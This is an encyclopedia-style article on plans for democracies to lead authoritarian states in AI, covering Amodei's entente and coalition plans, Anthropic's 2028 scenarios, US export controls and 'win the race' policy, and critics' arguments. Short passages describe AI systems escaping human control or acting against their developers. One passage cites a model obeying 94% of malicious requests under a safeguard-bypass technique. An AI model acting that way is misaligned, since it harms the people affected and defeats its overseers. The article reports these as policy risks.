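# Strategies for a Democratic Lead in AI and the Race They May Provoke

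## What it means for democracies to lead in AI

A democratic-lead strategy is an openly stated plan for democracies to gain a commanding advantage over authoritarian states in artificial intelligence (AI) and use it to set the terms of the international order. Many critics share supporters' fear of authoritarian AI, but object that declaring a bid for dominance speeds up rival programs and closes off cooperation that both sides may need.

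In practice, the authoritarian state in question is China. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, put the supporters' case in *2028* (2026), a policy paper: "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." The company reasons that the political systems in which the most advanced AI emerges will shape the rules and norms for its use. It also fears that powerful AI could free authoritarian governments from their dependence on human enforcers, which has always limited how far they can go. Anthropic has a commercial stake in the argument because it sells the kind of model whose lead it wants Washington to protect. President Donald Trump has stated a national version of the case: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote the line in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a critique of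 the whole approach.

A country may want to lead in AI purely out of self-interest. The claim that it ought to lead for everyone's sake requires a further premise. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that the country's victory would have to be much better for the world than a rival's, for instance because liberal democracies are less likely to abuse such power. Both kinds of argument appear in the debate, often in the same document. The entente strategy, which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei named in 2024, relies mainly on the moral premise. It calls for a coalition of democracies to take the lead and offer to share the benefits. The United States' "win the race" policy relies mainly on national interest and aims at American dominance.

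### Models, chips and export controls

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, able to write, program, analyze and increasingly to act on a computer without step-by-step instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers make one by training a network of simple processing units, using a vast number of examples to adjust the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. The result is in effect a very large file of numbers. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but anyone who has the file and enough chips can run it.

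"The lead" usually means how many months the best American and allied models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. In May 2026 Anthropic cited estimates of at least several months and thought a lead of 12 to 24 months might be possible. The company thinks countries also compete on adoption at home, sales abroad, and political stability while AI changes the economy. It ranks model quality first among these four fronts, but warns that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster and selling them cheaply around the world.

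Compute is the computing power that developers need to train and run models. It comes mainly from advanced chips, along with the software and data centers that support them. Developers also find better algorithms by running experiments on the same chips, so the amount of compute they have limits their research too.

Very few firms can make those chips, and most are in the United States or countries friendly to it. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, tracks three critical inputs: logic wafers, which do the calculations; high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data fast enough; and advanced packaging, which joins the parts. MacroPolo, a research group on the Chinese economy, maps where there are the fewest suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Each machine costs more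 than $150 million and takes 18 months to build. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. High-bandwidth memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, and Anthropic reports that China cannot yet produce it at scale. Strategists call advanced chips a chokepoint because a government can restrict a rival's supply if it can get a handful of companies and allied governments to cooperate.

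Export controls are the legal means of doing so. They limit the sale abroad of advanced chips and of the equipment for making them, and they work as a licensing system, which a government can tighten or loosen. The United States did both in 2026. In January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its stance on certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). In November BIS (2026) went the other way and issued a rule on remote access to what it calls "super intelligence" chips. (That is the Trump administration's name for all AI, not a claim about machines smarter than people.)

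The November rule was meant to close a gap in the controls on shipping chips, which had not stopped Chinese companies from renting the same chips in other countries. Anthropic's paper repeats a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a license if they go into data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies that are based in China or have a parent company there. The rule, which took effect on November 19, also requires licenses for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. Smuggling is a separate problem, and federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro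 and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

### How a follower catches up

A rival short of chips can still learn from the leader's models through distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Developers routinely distill their own models, but distilling another company's models is disputed. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, and says that this gives them near-frontier capability at a fraction of the cost. Training the student still takes chips, and Anthropic expects tighter chip controls to hamper distillation too.

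Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a follower even more. Most developers who publish weights keep the training data and methods to themselves, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes, though people often call their models "open source". A company can publish a closed model's weights later, but it cannot take back weights that others have copied. Users can also remove the safeguards. A leading country whose companies published their best weights would give its lead in models to everyone with the chips to run them.

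### Losing control, and AI that builds AI

Some of the dangers in this debate do not come from rival states. A country that won the AI race would gain nothing from being first if it then lost control of its own systems, meaning that they acted against their developers' intentions in ways the developers could not stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, drawing on evidence up to December 2025, judged that AI systems then lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously.

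In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which speeds up progress. In its full form, a system would design and develop its own successor without human help. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that, as of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, while people still chose which problems to work on. Full self-improvement could turn a lead of a few months into a very large one. It could also make loss of control more likely, because humans would understand less of what each new system had inherited from its predecessors.

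### Staying ahead, deterring attack, imposing terms

The size of the lead democracies need depends on what they want it for. Public arguments for a democratic lead tend to shift between aims that require leads of very different sizes.

The modest aim is to stay ahead, which requires only that the best American and allied models remain better than the best Chinese ones. This aim has no end point, and Anthropic is wary of the word "race" because the word can give the "false impression that there is a finish line."

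To deter an attack, a country must make its rivals expect that the attack would fail or do them too much harm. AI could help, for example by fixing security holes that a foreign power would use to break into an electricity grid. But a country that is behind in AI could still deter attack, just as small nuclear powers deter much stronger states, and leading in AI could still leave a country vulnerable.

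Imposing terms is far more demanding. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". In the debate over AI strategy, the term means an advantage large enough to impose terms on every rival. The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, because the dominant party may have to be safe from every existing and future attack. The United States and Russia, for example, have for decades been able to destroy each other, but neither can dictate to the other.

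Those who expect AI to meet that standard argue that machines able to do most or all human work would multiply a country's economic output and speed up its research. They expect overwhelming economic and technological superiority to become military superiority. Some writers also imagine AI that locates an enemy's missile submarines or runs a leak-proof missile defense, which would cancel the enemy's nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts this, arguing that countermeasures could thwart even efforts directed by a superintelligence. Others think spies would make any advantage short-lived.

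Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the idea of an AI race depends on the possibility of a decisive strategic advantage. A race needs a finishing state, and they consider this the only plausible one; nobody speaks of a race for gross domestic product. If AI cannot deliver such an advantage, the loser would be worse off but would escape domination and may eventually catch up, so it would be harder to justify taking large risks to avoid losing.

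Much of the language about a democratic lead falls somewhere between deterrence and domination. Anthropic writes that a lead would let democracies "achieve favorable terms with authoritarian states." This could mean ordinary bargaining from strength, in which the weaker party can still walk away, or terms that the weaker party has no choice but to accept, and a reader in Beijing has to guess which is meant.

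### Building a lead and declaring one

A government can do three things about a lead, and it can do the earlier ones without the later.

A democratic government can build a lead in AI by financing data centers and chip plants, attracting researchers and controlling exports. It can also announce the lead as a national goal and state publicly what the lead is for.

A rival learns more at each step. If the other side only builds, the rival learns what that side will be able to do but has to infer why. If the other side also announces a goal, the rival learns that it intends to keep the gap open however the rival behaves. Trump announced such a goal when he insisted that the United States leads China "and all others, and will continue to do so." Once the other side announces a use for its lead, the rival learns what it stands to lose by coming second. If that use is to set rules the rival must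 live under, second place looks much worse, and a government that had been content to follow at a distance has a reason to compete for first.

The critics' case rests mainly on the two kinds of announcement. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh drew a similar distinction in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), assessing the risks of the race narrative alongside those of an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a higher chance of conflict. An anthology from the Bennett School at Cambridge (2026), with contributors from diplomacy, national security and economics, challenges the picture of AI as a zero-sum competition. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a strategic reason why words could matter. They argue that racing makes sense only if another power is racing or is likely to, and that a country can influence whether its opponent does.

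Pursuing a lead and declaring one are hard to separate in practice. Export controls are public law, and China can infer a good deal about American intentions from them without any speech. Democracies also cannot easily spend large sums in secret, and a coalition needs some stated purpose to hold it together. A supporter can add that a visible buildup with no stated purpose might alarm a rival more than one with a declared purpose and assurances. So the critics have to show that the declarations do harm beyond what the chips and the controls would have done anyway.

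### Who is involved, and where they part

The American government sets the export controls and says it aims to win the race. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan matter because of their chip industries. Several American companies are both building a lead and arguing for one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued, much as Amodei does, that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching advanced AI first. The democracies' rivals are China's government, under the Chinese Communist Party, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot, which build models, and Huawei, which makes chips. Critics of seeking a lead are mostly academics and AI risk researchers. Rendall and colleagues, among the most recent, warn that a race could end in the United States being overtaken, in war, or in humanity losing control of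 AI.

Supporters and critics disagree on four main questions:

- Can democracies open up a large lead and keep it, when followers can distill models, download open weights and find ways around chip controls?
- Would the country in front use its margin to slow down and make AI safer, or would it keep running?
- Does a declared bid for dominance push China to race harder, or even to sabotage or attack, or would China compete just as hard without it?
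- Does the strategy rule out agreements with China on shared dangers, or does a strong lead, as Anthropic believes, make such agreements easier to get?

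## The plan for a coalition of democracies that leads and sets the terms

Dario Amodei has set out the coalition plan in several essays since October 2024, and Anthropic added a policy paper in May 2026. The essays and the paper start from a forecast that AI will soon be the main source of military and economic power. If that is right, it matters a great deal which governments get AI first.

### An early statement of the case

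Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case a few months before Amodei in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), a book-length series of essays with a chapter titled "The Free World Must Prevail". *The Hopium Wars* (2024), by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, criticizes the coalition plan. It calls Aschenbrenner's series influential and cites its forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". AGI here means AI that can do essentially all mental tasks at least as well as people.

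Aschenbrenner expected such systems to take over AI research and soon produce successors far beyond human ability. A country that reached that point even a year or two before its rivals would have weapons they could not match. He compared the gap to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with far better technology routed a large Iraqi army in about 100 hours of ground fighting. He also warned that American labs guarded their research so poorly that Chinese spies could steal it.

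His remedy was a government-led AGI project, backed by a tight alliance of democracies. The alliance would share the peaceful benefits with a wider group of countries that agreed not to build AGI themselves. He wanted the lead to be large enough that the United States could give up part of it to make the technology safe. Most of this reappears in Amodei's plan, but Amodei does not ask the government to take over development.

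### The entente strategy, step by step

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mostly about the benefits AI could bring. He predicted, for example, that AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. The geopolitical plan is a small part of the essay, but it depends on the rest, because those benefits are what the democracies would have to offer.

Amodei justified the plan by writing that AI-powered authoritarianism seems "too terrible to contemplate" (reprinted with comments in North, 2025). He argued that democracies must therefore be able to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. He wanted them to use that position to keep autocracies from overpowering them and to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. The second goal would take much more power than the first. Democracies could protect themselves with good defenses,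 but to stop abuses inside another country they would have to change how its government behaves.

Amodei called his method an "entente strategy" and described it in a passage that Tegmark quotes. The coalition first secures its own supply chain. It then scales quickly by training larger models on more computing power, while blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Both measures widen the gap between the best democratic models and the best rival ones. Amodei wanted a "clear advantage" and added that even a temporary one would count.

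The coalition then turns its lead in models into "robust military superiority", which Amodei called the stick. The carrot is an offer to share the benefits of powerful AI with "a wider and wider group of countries" if they support the coalition's strategy to promote democracy. He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the program under which the United States began offering other countries civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. The comparison is loose, because countries that took American reactors had to promise to use them peacefully, while countries that accept Amodei's offer would have to support a political program.

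Each country that joins makes the coalition stronger and leaves those outside more isolated. Amodei hoped that eventually even the worst adversaries would be better off accepting the same bargain as everyone else. They would "give up competing with democracies" to receive the benefits and avoid fighting a superior foe. He therefore thought a temporary advantage might be enough, since the democracies "may be able to parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage" by getting a lasting settlement before their rivals caught up.

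The plan needs a coalition for practical as well as moral reasons. The United States needs allied governments to help it cut off a rival's access to advanced chips. RAND's *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China* (2025) lists other things allies can contribute. They may have advanced AI of their own, can open or close their markets to a rival's products, and have relationships with powerful third countries.

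The name "entente" seems to have come from RAND, an American research organization that advises the government. Tegmark wrote that both RAND and Amodei used the word, and a footnote in Amodei's essay credits it to a then forthcoming RAND paper. RAND does not seem to have published a paper under that title, so there is no fuller RAND version to compare with Amodei's.

### An "eternal 1991"

Amodei hoped the strategy might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies have the upper hand and "Fukuyama's dreams are realized." The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama had argued that liberal democracy no longer had a serious ideological rival. That moment passed, and Amodei wanted AI to make such an advantage last. A ruling communist party, however, would associate 1991 with the Soviet party's loss of power.

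If the plan succeeded, the democracies would be too strong for autocracies to conquer or sabotage. They would also win what Amodei called "the information war" by countering foreign propaganda and offering people in closed countries information and AI services that their governments could not block or monitor. He thought there was a good chance that free information undermines authoritarian rule, in which case autocrats would face pressure from their own citizens as well as from the coalition.

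North doubts much of this. He thinks authoritarian governments are quite good at controlling airwaves and handsets, and he sees no obvious way for the West's AI to get around those controls. He also considers Atoms for Peace a disappointment, because the nuclear standoff went on. His best point is that a government could do great damage with a second-rate model, much as a terrorist could with a "dirty" bomb in a suitcase. Military superiority might deter an invasion, but it is much less useful against sabotage or disinformation, which autocracies already carry out against stronger countries.

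### Limits on what democracies may do

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes as a sequel to *Machines of Loving Grace*. In it, he asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If one nation's military owned it and other nations had nothing similar, he writes, the contest would be like a war between humans and mice.

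Amodei considers two reasons to think the danger is smaller. The first is that nuclear weapons would still deter an attacker. He replies that powerful AI might find and strike missile submarines, manipulate the people who run nuclear forces, or disable the satellites that detect launches. He admits that all of this may be infeasible but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that. The second is that countries could develop countermeasures, such as drones to fight drones. He answers that they would need comparably powerful AI to do so. Since each generation of AI can help build the next, the leading country might also extend its lead.

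A stable balance of power would not satisfy him either, because the world could split into autocratic blocs, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with each government using AI to control its own people. This is the main reason he gives for wanting democracies to be clearly ahead. Parity might protect democracies from conquest, but it would not help people living under an AI-equipped dictatorship.

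Amodei now puts denying chips to China at the top of his list of defenses, calling it "perhaps the most important single action we can take". He argues that China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical years for building powerful AI probably fall within that gap. He rejects the argument that selling chips to China helps America win by spreading American technology. He compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

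The plan now includes limits on the democracies themselves. When Amodei ranks those who might use AI to seize power, he puts the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with strong AI second. Democracies have safeguards against turning their armies and spies on their own citizens, but a government could get around them with AI tools because these need so few people to run them. He observes that some democracies are already letting the safeguards erode.

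He would let democracies defend themselves with AI by any means that would not make them resemble the autocracies they oppose. This rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He finds it harder to draw a line on fully autonomous weapons and on AI that advises on strategy, because democracies may need both. He fears that a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation, and he suggests oversight from outside the executive branch. He would use the limits that democracies accept as a precedent for an international taboo, and would treat some uses of AI for repression as crimes against humanity.

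He also raises the possibility that powerful AI makes autocracy so dangerous that it "is simply not a form of government that people can accept", an idea more radical than anything in the 2024 plan. He describes this as a stronger version of his position and does not fully commit to it. The 2024 plan offered autocracies a bargain, but it is hard to see what a government could bargain for if its existence were the problem.

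### Two stories about 2028

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic describes two ways the competition could go by 2028, when it expects AI to be transforming economies and armies. In the version it wants, Washington tightens chip controls, disrupts distillation by Chinese labs and speeds up the use of AI at home. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing, so China takes until 2029 or 2030 to match a major American model released in 2028. Chinese AI companies compete for customers only in a narrow group of autocracies. Anthropic thinks the American lead would attract allies, who would enlarge both the market for American AI and the coalition that sets the rules, and that the larger coalition would in turn strengthen the lead.

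In the scenario the plan is meant to prevent, Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China deploys them faster in its economy and armed forces. Its hackers gain further access to critical infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba data centers spread through poorer countries, running cheap models on older chips.

The company makes three requests of policymakers:

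- tighten the controls on smuggled chips, foreign data centers and chipmaking equipment, and spend more on enforcement;
- restrict Chinese access to American models, for instance with a law making clear that distilling them without permission is illegal, and help American labs share intelligence about it;
- keep promoting exports of American AI, so that other countries build on it before Chinese suppliers arrive.

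Anthropic also argues that a large lead would be good for safety. In a close race, it says, companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models without proper checks, and governments would hesitate to regulate. The paper also cites evidence that Chinese labs are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about a Chinese lead, but they do not establish that American labs would become more careful if they were further ahead.

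The coalition has a much smaller role in this paper than in Amodei's essays. In the paper's good scenario, every leading lab is American, and its requests are mainly directed at Washington. Allies supply chips and equipment, buy American AI and support American rules, so the promise to share the benefits has largely become a chance to buy them. The paper's strategy is therefore close to the national version, although it refers to democracies throughout.

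The two stories also leave out several possibilities, such as Washington tightening every control and China catching up anyway, or the United States keeping its lead and then losing control of its own systems. Because American policy decides the outcome in both stories, they illustrate Anthropic's argument but cannot test it. In July, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that the company was again asking for tighter export controls and warning that Chinese rivals were closing the gap rapidly through distillation.

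### A coalition that anyone may join

A month after the 2028 paper, the coalition was back at the center of the plan. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), compares a country that is three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Much of the essay concerns rules at home, including a government power to block dangerous models, which Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, calls an important argument. Amodei wants democracies to adopt such rules together and gives the coalition six tasks:

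- share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among members and deny them to adversaries;
- coordinate rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and work together against misuse by groups such as terrorists;
- spread the benefits, for instance by harmonizing the approval of new drugs so that AI-designed medicines reach patients sooner;
- defend one another against adversaries' AI, with enough cyberdefenses, drones and classified computing power for all;
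- reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home;
- coordinate economic policy, because mass unemployment in one country could spread to others.

The main change is in the terms of entry. The 2024 plan offered countries benefits in exchange for supporting a strategy to promote democracy. Amodei now wants to begin with like-minded democracies and then admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet the coalition's standards. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and ideally the whole world would eventually join. If it did not, the coalition would be well placed to "contain and outcompete the regimes that remain committed to repression."

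In principle, even China could join if it gave up AI-powered repression, but Amodei regards the Communist Party as the leading practitioner of such repression. He does not say who would judge whether an applicant met the standards, or what would happen to a member that stopped meeting them. Both details matter to any government deciding whether the offer is real.

Other proposed coalitions rely less on military strength. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls for an "economic entente" of democracies that would admit AI services to its markets only if they met verifiable safety standards. The reasoning is that chip controls only buy time, because dangerous capabilities take less computing power as algorithms improve, and open-weight models have already spread. Access to rich markets might remain a source of leverage for longer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT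 for AI* (2025) would combine an American-led partnership of allies with AI counterparts to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both nuclear institutions include China, so a coalition need not replace wider agreements.

Amodei has since put more weight on time. In a September 2026 article quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), he argued that his measures could significantly widen America's lead over the next three to five years, but acknowledged that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation.

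### The argument in five premises

Put together, the essays and the policy paper amount to an argument like this:

1. Powerful AI will decide which countries have military and economic power.
2. Someone will build it, whether or not democracies do.
3. An autocratic government that had it could make repression permanent at home, and might extend it abroad.
4. Democracies can win a lead and keep it long enough to use it.
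5. A coalition of democracies would use that lead better than its rivals would, without turning it on its own citizens.

Therefore democracies should form a coalition, take the lead and use it to set the terms.

*The twilight of tech unilateralism*, a critical account of American technology policy, reduces the thinking behind the plan to four claims: competition between the US and China matters above all else, AGI is close, whoever builds it first will probably win, and America's main advantage is its control over chips. It attributes them to Amodei, to President Biden's national security adviser Jake Sullivan and to Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. The summary fits the strategic half of the argument and explains its appeal to both parties, though it leaves out the moral half. Someone who cared only about American power could accept all four claims,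 but Amodei's argument also requires that autocracy be uniquely dangerous and democracies comparatively safe.

The plan's most important premise is that AI will decide military power. If it is false, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, taking large risks to avoid losing the race is hard to justify. Much of the support for this premise is analogy, such as the one about the Marines and the swordsmen. There is direct evidence in cybersecurity. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, using its Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker with such a model could have looked for the same bugs first. There is no comparable evidence that AI can find submarines or defeat a nuclear deterrent.

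The claim that democracies can win a useful lead gets the most detailed support, nearly all of it about chips. The Hoover Institution (2024) also wanted America and its friends to avoid a "world-changing surprise" from enemies' AI, but it warned against assuming that these countries were far ahead. It judged that competence was already widespread and that available computing power might be what mattered. On this view, the plan depends almost entirely on enforcing chip controls, because the coalition would have little else to hold its rivals back.

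Amodei and Anthropic both argue that AI could make repression permanent by ending dictators' dependence on human enforcers. China already uses AI surveillance against the Uyghurs, so the tools exist. But the claim that such a regime could last indefinitely is a guess, because no government of this kind has ever existed.

Advocates of the coalition say much less about whether everyone could agree to stop. Amodei calls stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because the recipe is simple, the rewards are enormous and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a halt. Yet he also calls chips and the tools for making them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. If governments can use that bottleneck to deny chips to a rival, they might also be able to use it to check that the rival is complying with an agreement to slow down. He does not consider this possibility, and it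 deserves an answer because the case for seeking a lead is much weaker if both sides could verifiably slow down.

The plan's least defended premise is that a coalition of democracies would use its power well. Amodei gives more reasons to doubt this than to believe it, and he responds with a list of reforms, some of which are not yet law in the United States, the country that would lead the coalition. He complains that American agencies can buy citizens' data from private companies and analyze it in bulk, and he wants a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. By his own standards, the United States would need to make changes before it qualified for membership. The 2028 paper hardly discusses whether the coalition would use its power well, and Current Affairs objects that Amodei is handing this power to the American military under its present leadership.

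The argument also needs a premise missing from the list, which is that the democracies can control what they build even while building it quickly. Amodei accepts that taking time over safety is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead of authoritarian states. Tegmark points out that supporters of the entente agree that AI could escape human control and differ only in predicting that it will not. A commenter on his post thought the crux was whether losing control of AI is more likely, or worse, than permanent authoritarian rule. Which outcome people fear more will determine whether they accept some haste to prevent dictatorship or see the haste itself as the danger.

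Finally, a person could accept every premise and still support only part of Amodei's plan. The premises are good reasons for democracies not to fall behind, but Amodei's case for setting terms for everyone else also relies on the claim that a balance of power would leave people in autocracies with no way out. Someone who thinks democracies should protect themselves, but not try to change how other countries are governed, could support the chip controls and the shared defenses without the final bargain.

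## "Winning the race" as United States policy

The American government was already seeking a commanding lead over China before Amodei wrote about an entente. Officials first sought a lead in chips, and over about four years this goal grew into a declared race for dominance in AI.

### From a lead in chips to "global dominance"

China's State Council alarmed American defense circles in 2017 with a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The next year, Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. In its final report in March 2021, the commission asked for more federal research money, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. It also recommended that the United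 States stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking.

President Biden's adviser Jake Sullivan abandoned that kind of target in a speech in September 2022. He said Washington had long used a "sliding scale" and aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". That goal can never be fully met, so it gave officials a permanent reason to tighten the controls. Three weeks later, in October, the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, a month before ChatGPT came out.

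Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 extended the aim from chips to AI itself. It directed agencies to keep the United States ahead in developing safe and trustworthy AI, to use AI for national security, and to work toward international rules. Officials seem to have given the lead more weight in private than the memorandum did. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China".

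Donald Trump reached a similar view, with less theory behind it. He told the YouTuber Logan Paul in 2024 that AI was dangerous, but that if it was going to happen, "we have to take the lead over China". Smith (2025), in *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?*, calls this remark part of Trump's deepest engagement with the subject before the election. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. In July 2025 his administration published its AI Action Plan under the title *Winning the Race*. According to its first line, the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". The next day, the White House promised "a new era of artificial intelligence dominance" in a press release, *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025).

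Biden's officials presented the lead as a security measure. Trump's administration put it in the title of its policy and used it to justify other measures, including fewer regulations, faster construction of data centers and more government purchases of AI. In December 2025, Trump signed an order against what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls a costly patchwork of state laws.

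The United States pursues this policy abroad through two programs. Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order on the day the Action Plan came out. It invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data-center equipment, models and applications, with federal help in financing the sale. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, an initiative for a shared AI supply chain that runs from critical minerals and energy to chips and data centers. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies, joined a month later.

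### "We can't pause"

By the autumn of 2026, officials were citing the race mainly to answer calls for a slowdown. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the government to support international efforts to pace the automation of AI research. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in June that China getting ahead was America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On September 8 he rejected a pause, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Center for American Progress, 2026, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*). At a Breitbart News event the same month, he said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." *Let's compete with China on AI social impact* (Elgan, 2026) quotes this and similar statements and argues that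 American advances soon spread to China anyway.

On September 12 Amodei himself said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. The next day Trump blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said the United States was ahead of China and should stay there "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He also suggested that winning would help with the risks.

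Bessent and Trump gave different reasons. Bessent objected that China would not join a pause, so a credible Chinese offer to join would at least weaken his objection. Stan (2026) reported in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* that by early October he was planning to propose a joint warning system for AI incidents. Trump wanted to keep the lead for its own sake, and China could not change that by slowing down too.

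Talk of winning the AI race is common in both parties. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called it essential to keep "a decisive lead in the AI race", according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. The Democratic senator Chris Coons has said that American prosperity and safety depend on winning it.

### A lead that never comes back

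Chris Brose, the president of the defense technology company Anduril, gives a reason, missing from these slogans, why second place would be so bad. Thiessen (2026) built a Washington Post column, *The AI danger that matters most?*, on Brose's reasoning. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in long-range missiles during the Cold War, Thiessen argues, the United States could have caught up by building more of them. AI may be different, because better AI helps to build better AI. A country that fell behind would face a rival with better tools for improving its AI, and Brose thinks it could become "impossible for you to ever catch up". Both men conclude that the United States should be careful but must not slow down.

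A simple model shows how much this argument assumes. Let *A* stand for how capable a country's AI is, and suppose that it grows at the rate *kAᵖ*, where *k* is a constant and *p* measures how strongly better AI speeds up further progress. If two countries follow this same equation and one starts six months behind, it stays six months behind whatever *p* is. What changes is how much six months are worth:

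- If *p* is 1, growth is exponential and the leader stays ahead by a fixed ratio. Where capability doubles every six months, the leader's AI is always twice as good.
- If *p* is greater than 1, the ratio itself keeps growing, and a gap of six months can eventually become overwhelming.
- If *p* is less than 1, each improvement is harder to find than the last, the ratio shrinks toward 1, and the lead gradually stops being worth much.

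Brose's warning therefore holds only if *p* stays above 1 for long enough to matter and the follower cannot narrow the gap by copying the leader's models or buying more chips. Both conditions could hold, and the consequences of being wrong about them would be severe, which is the best reason to take the argument seriously. Anduril sells AI-driven weapons, so Brose has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but that interest does not affect whether the reasoning is sound.

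The argument fits poorly with the views of some of the administration's own advisers. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong." An adviser who holds this view can still want America to win, but needs a different definition of winning.

### How the policy differs from the coalition plan

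| | Coalition plan | "Win the race" policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | A group of democracies, with the United States in front | The United States |
| What victory means | Autocracies accept the coalition's terms | The world runs on American technology |
| What allies get | Shared chips, shared benefits and a common defense | American AI to buy and a place in the supply chain |
| Advanced chips for China | None | Some, under license, but not the best |

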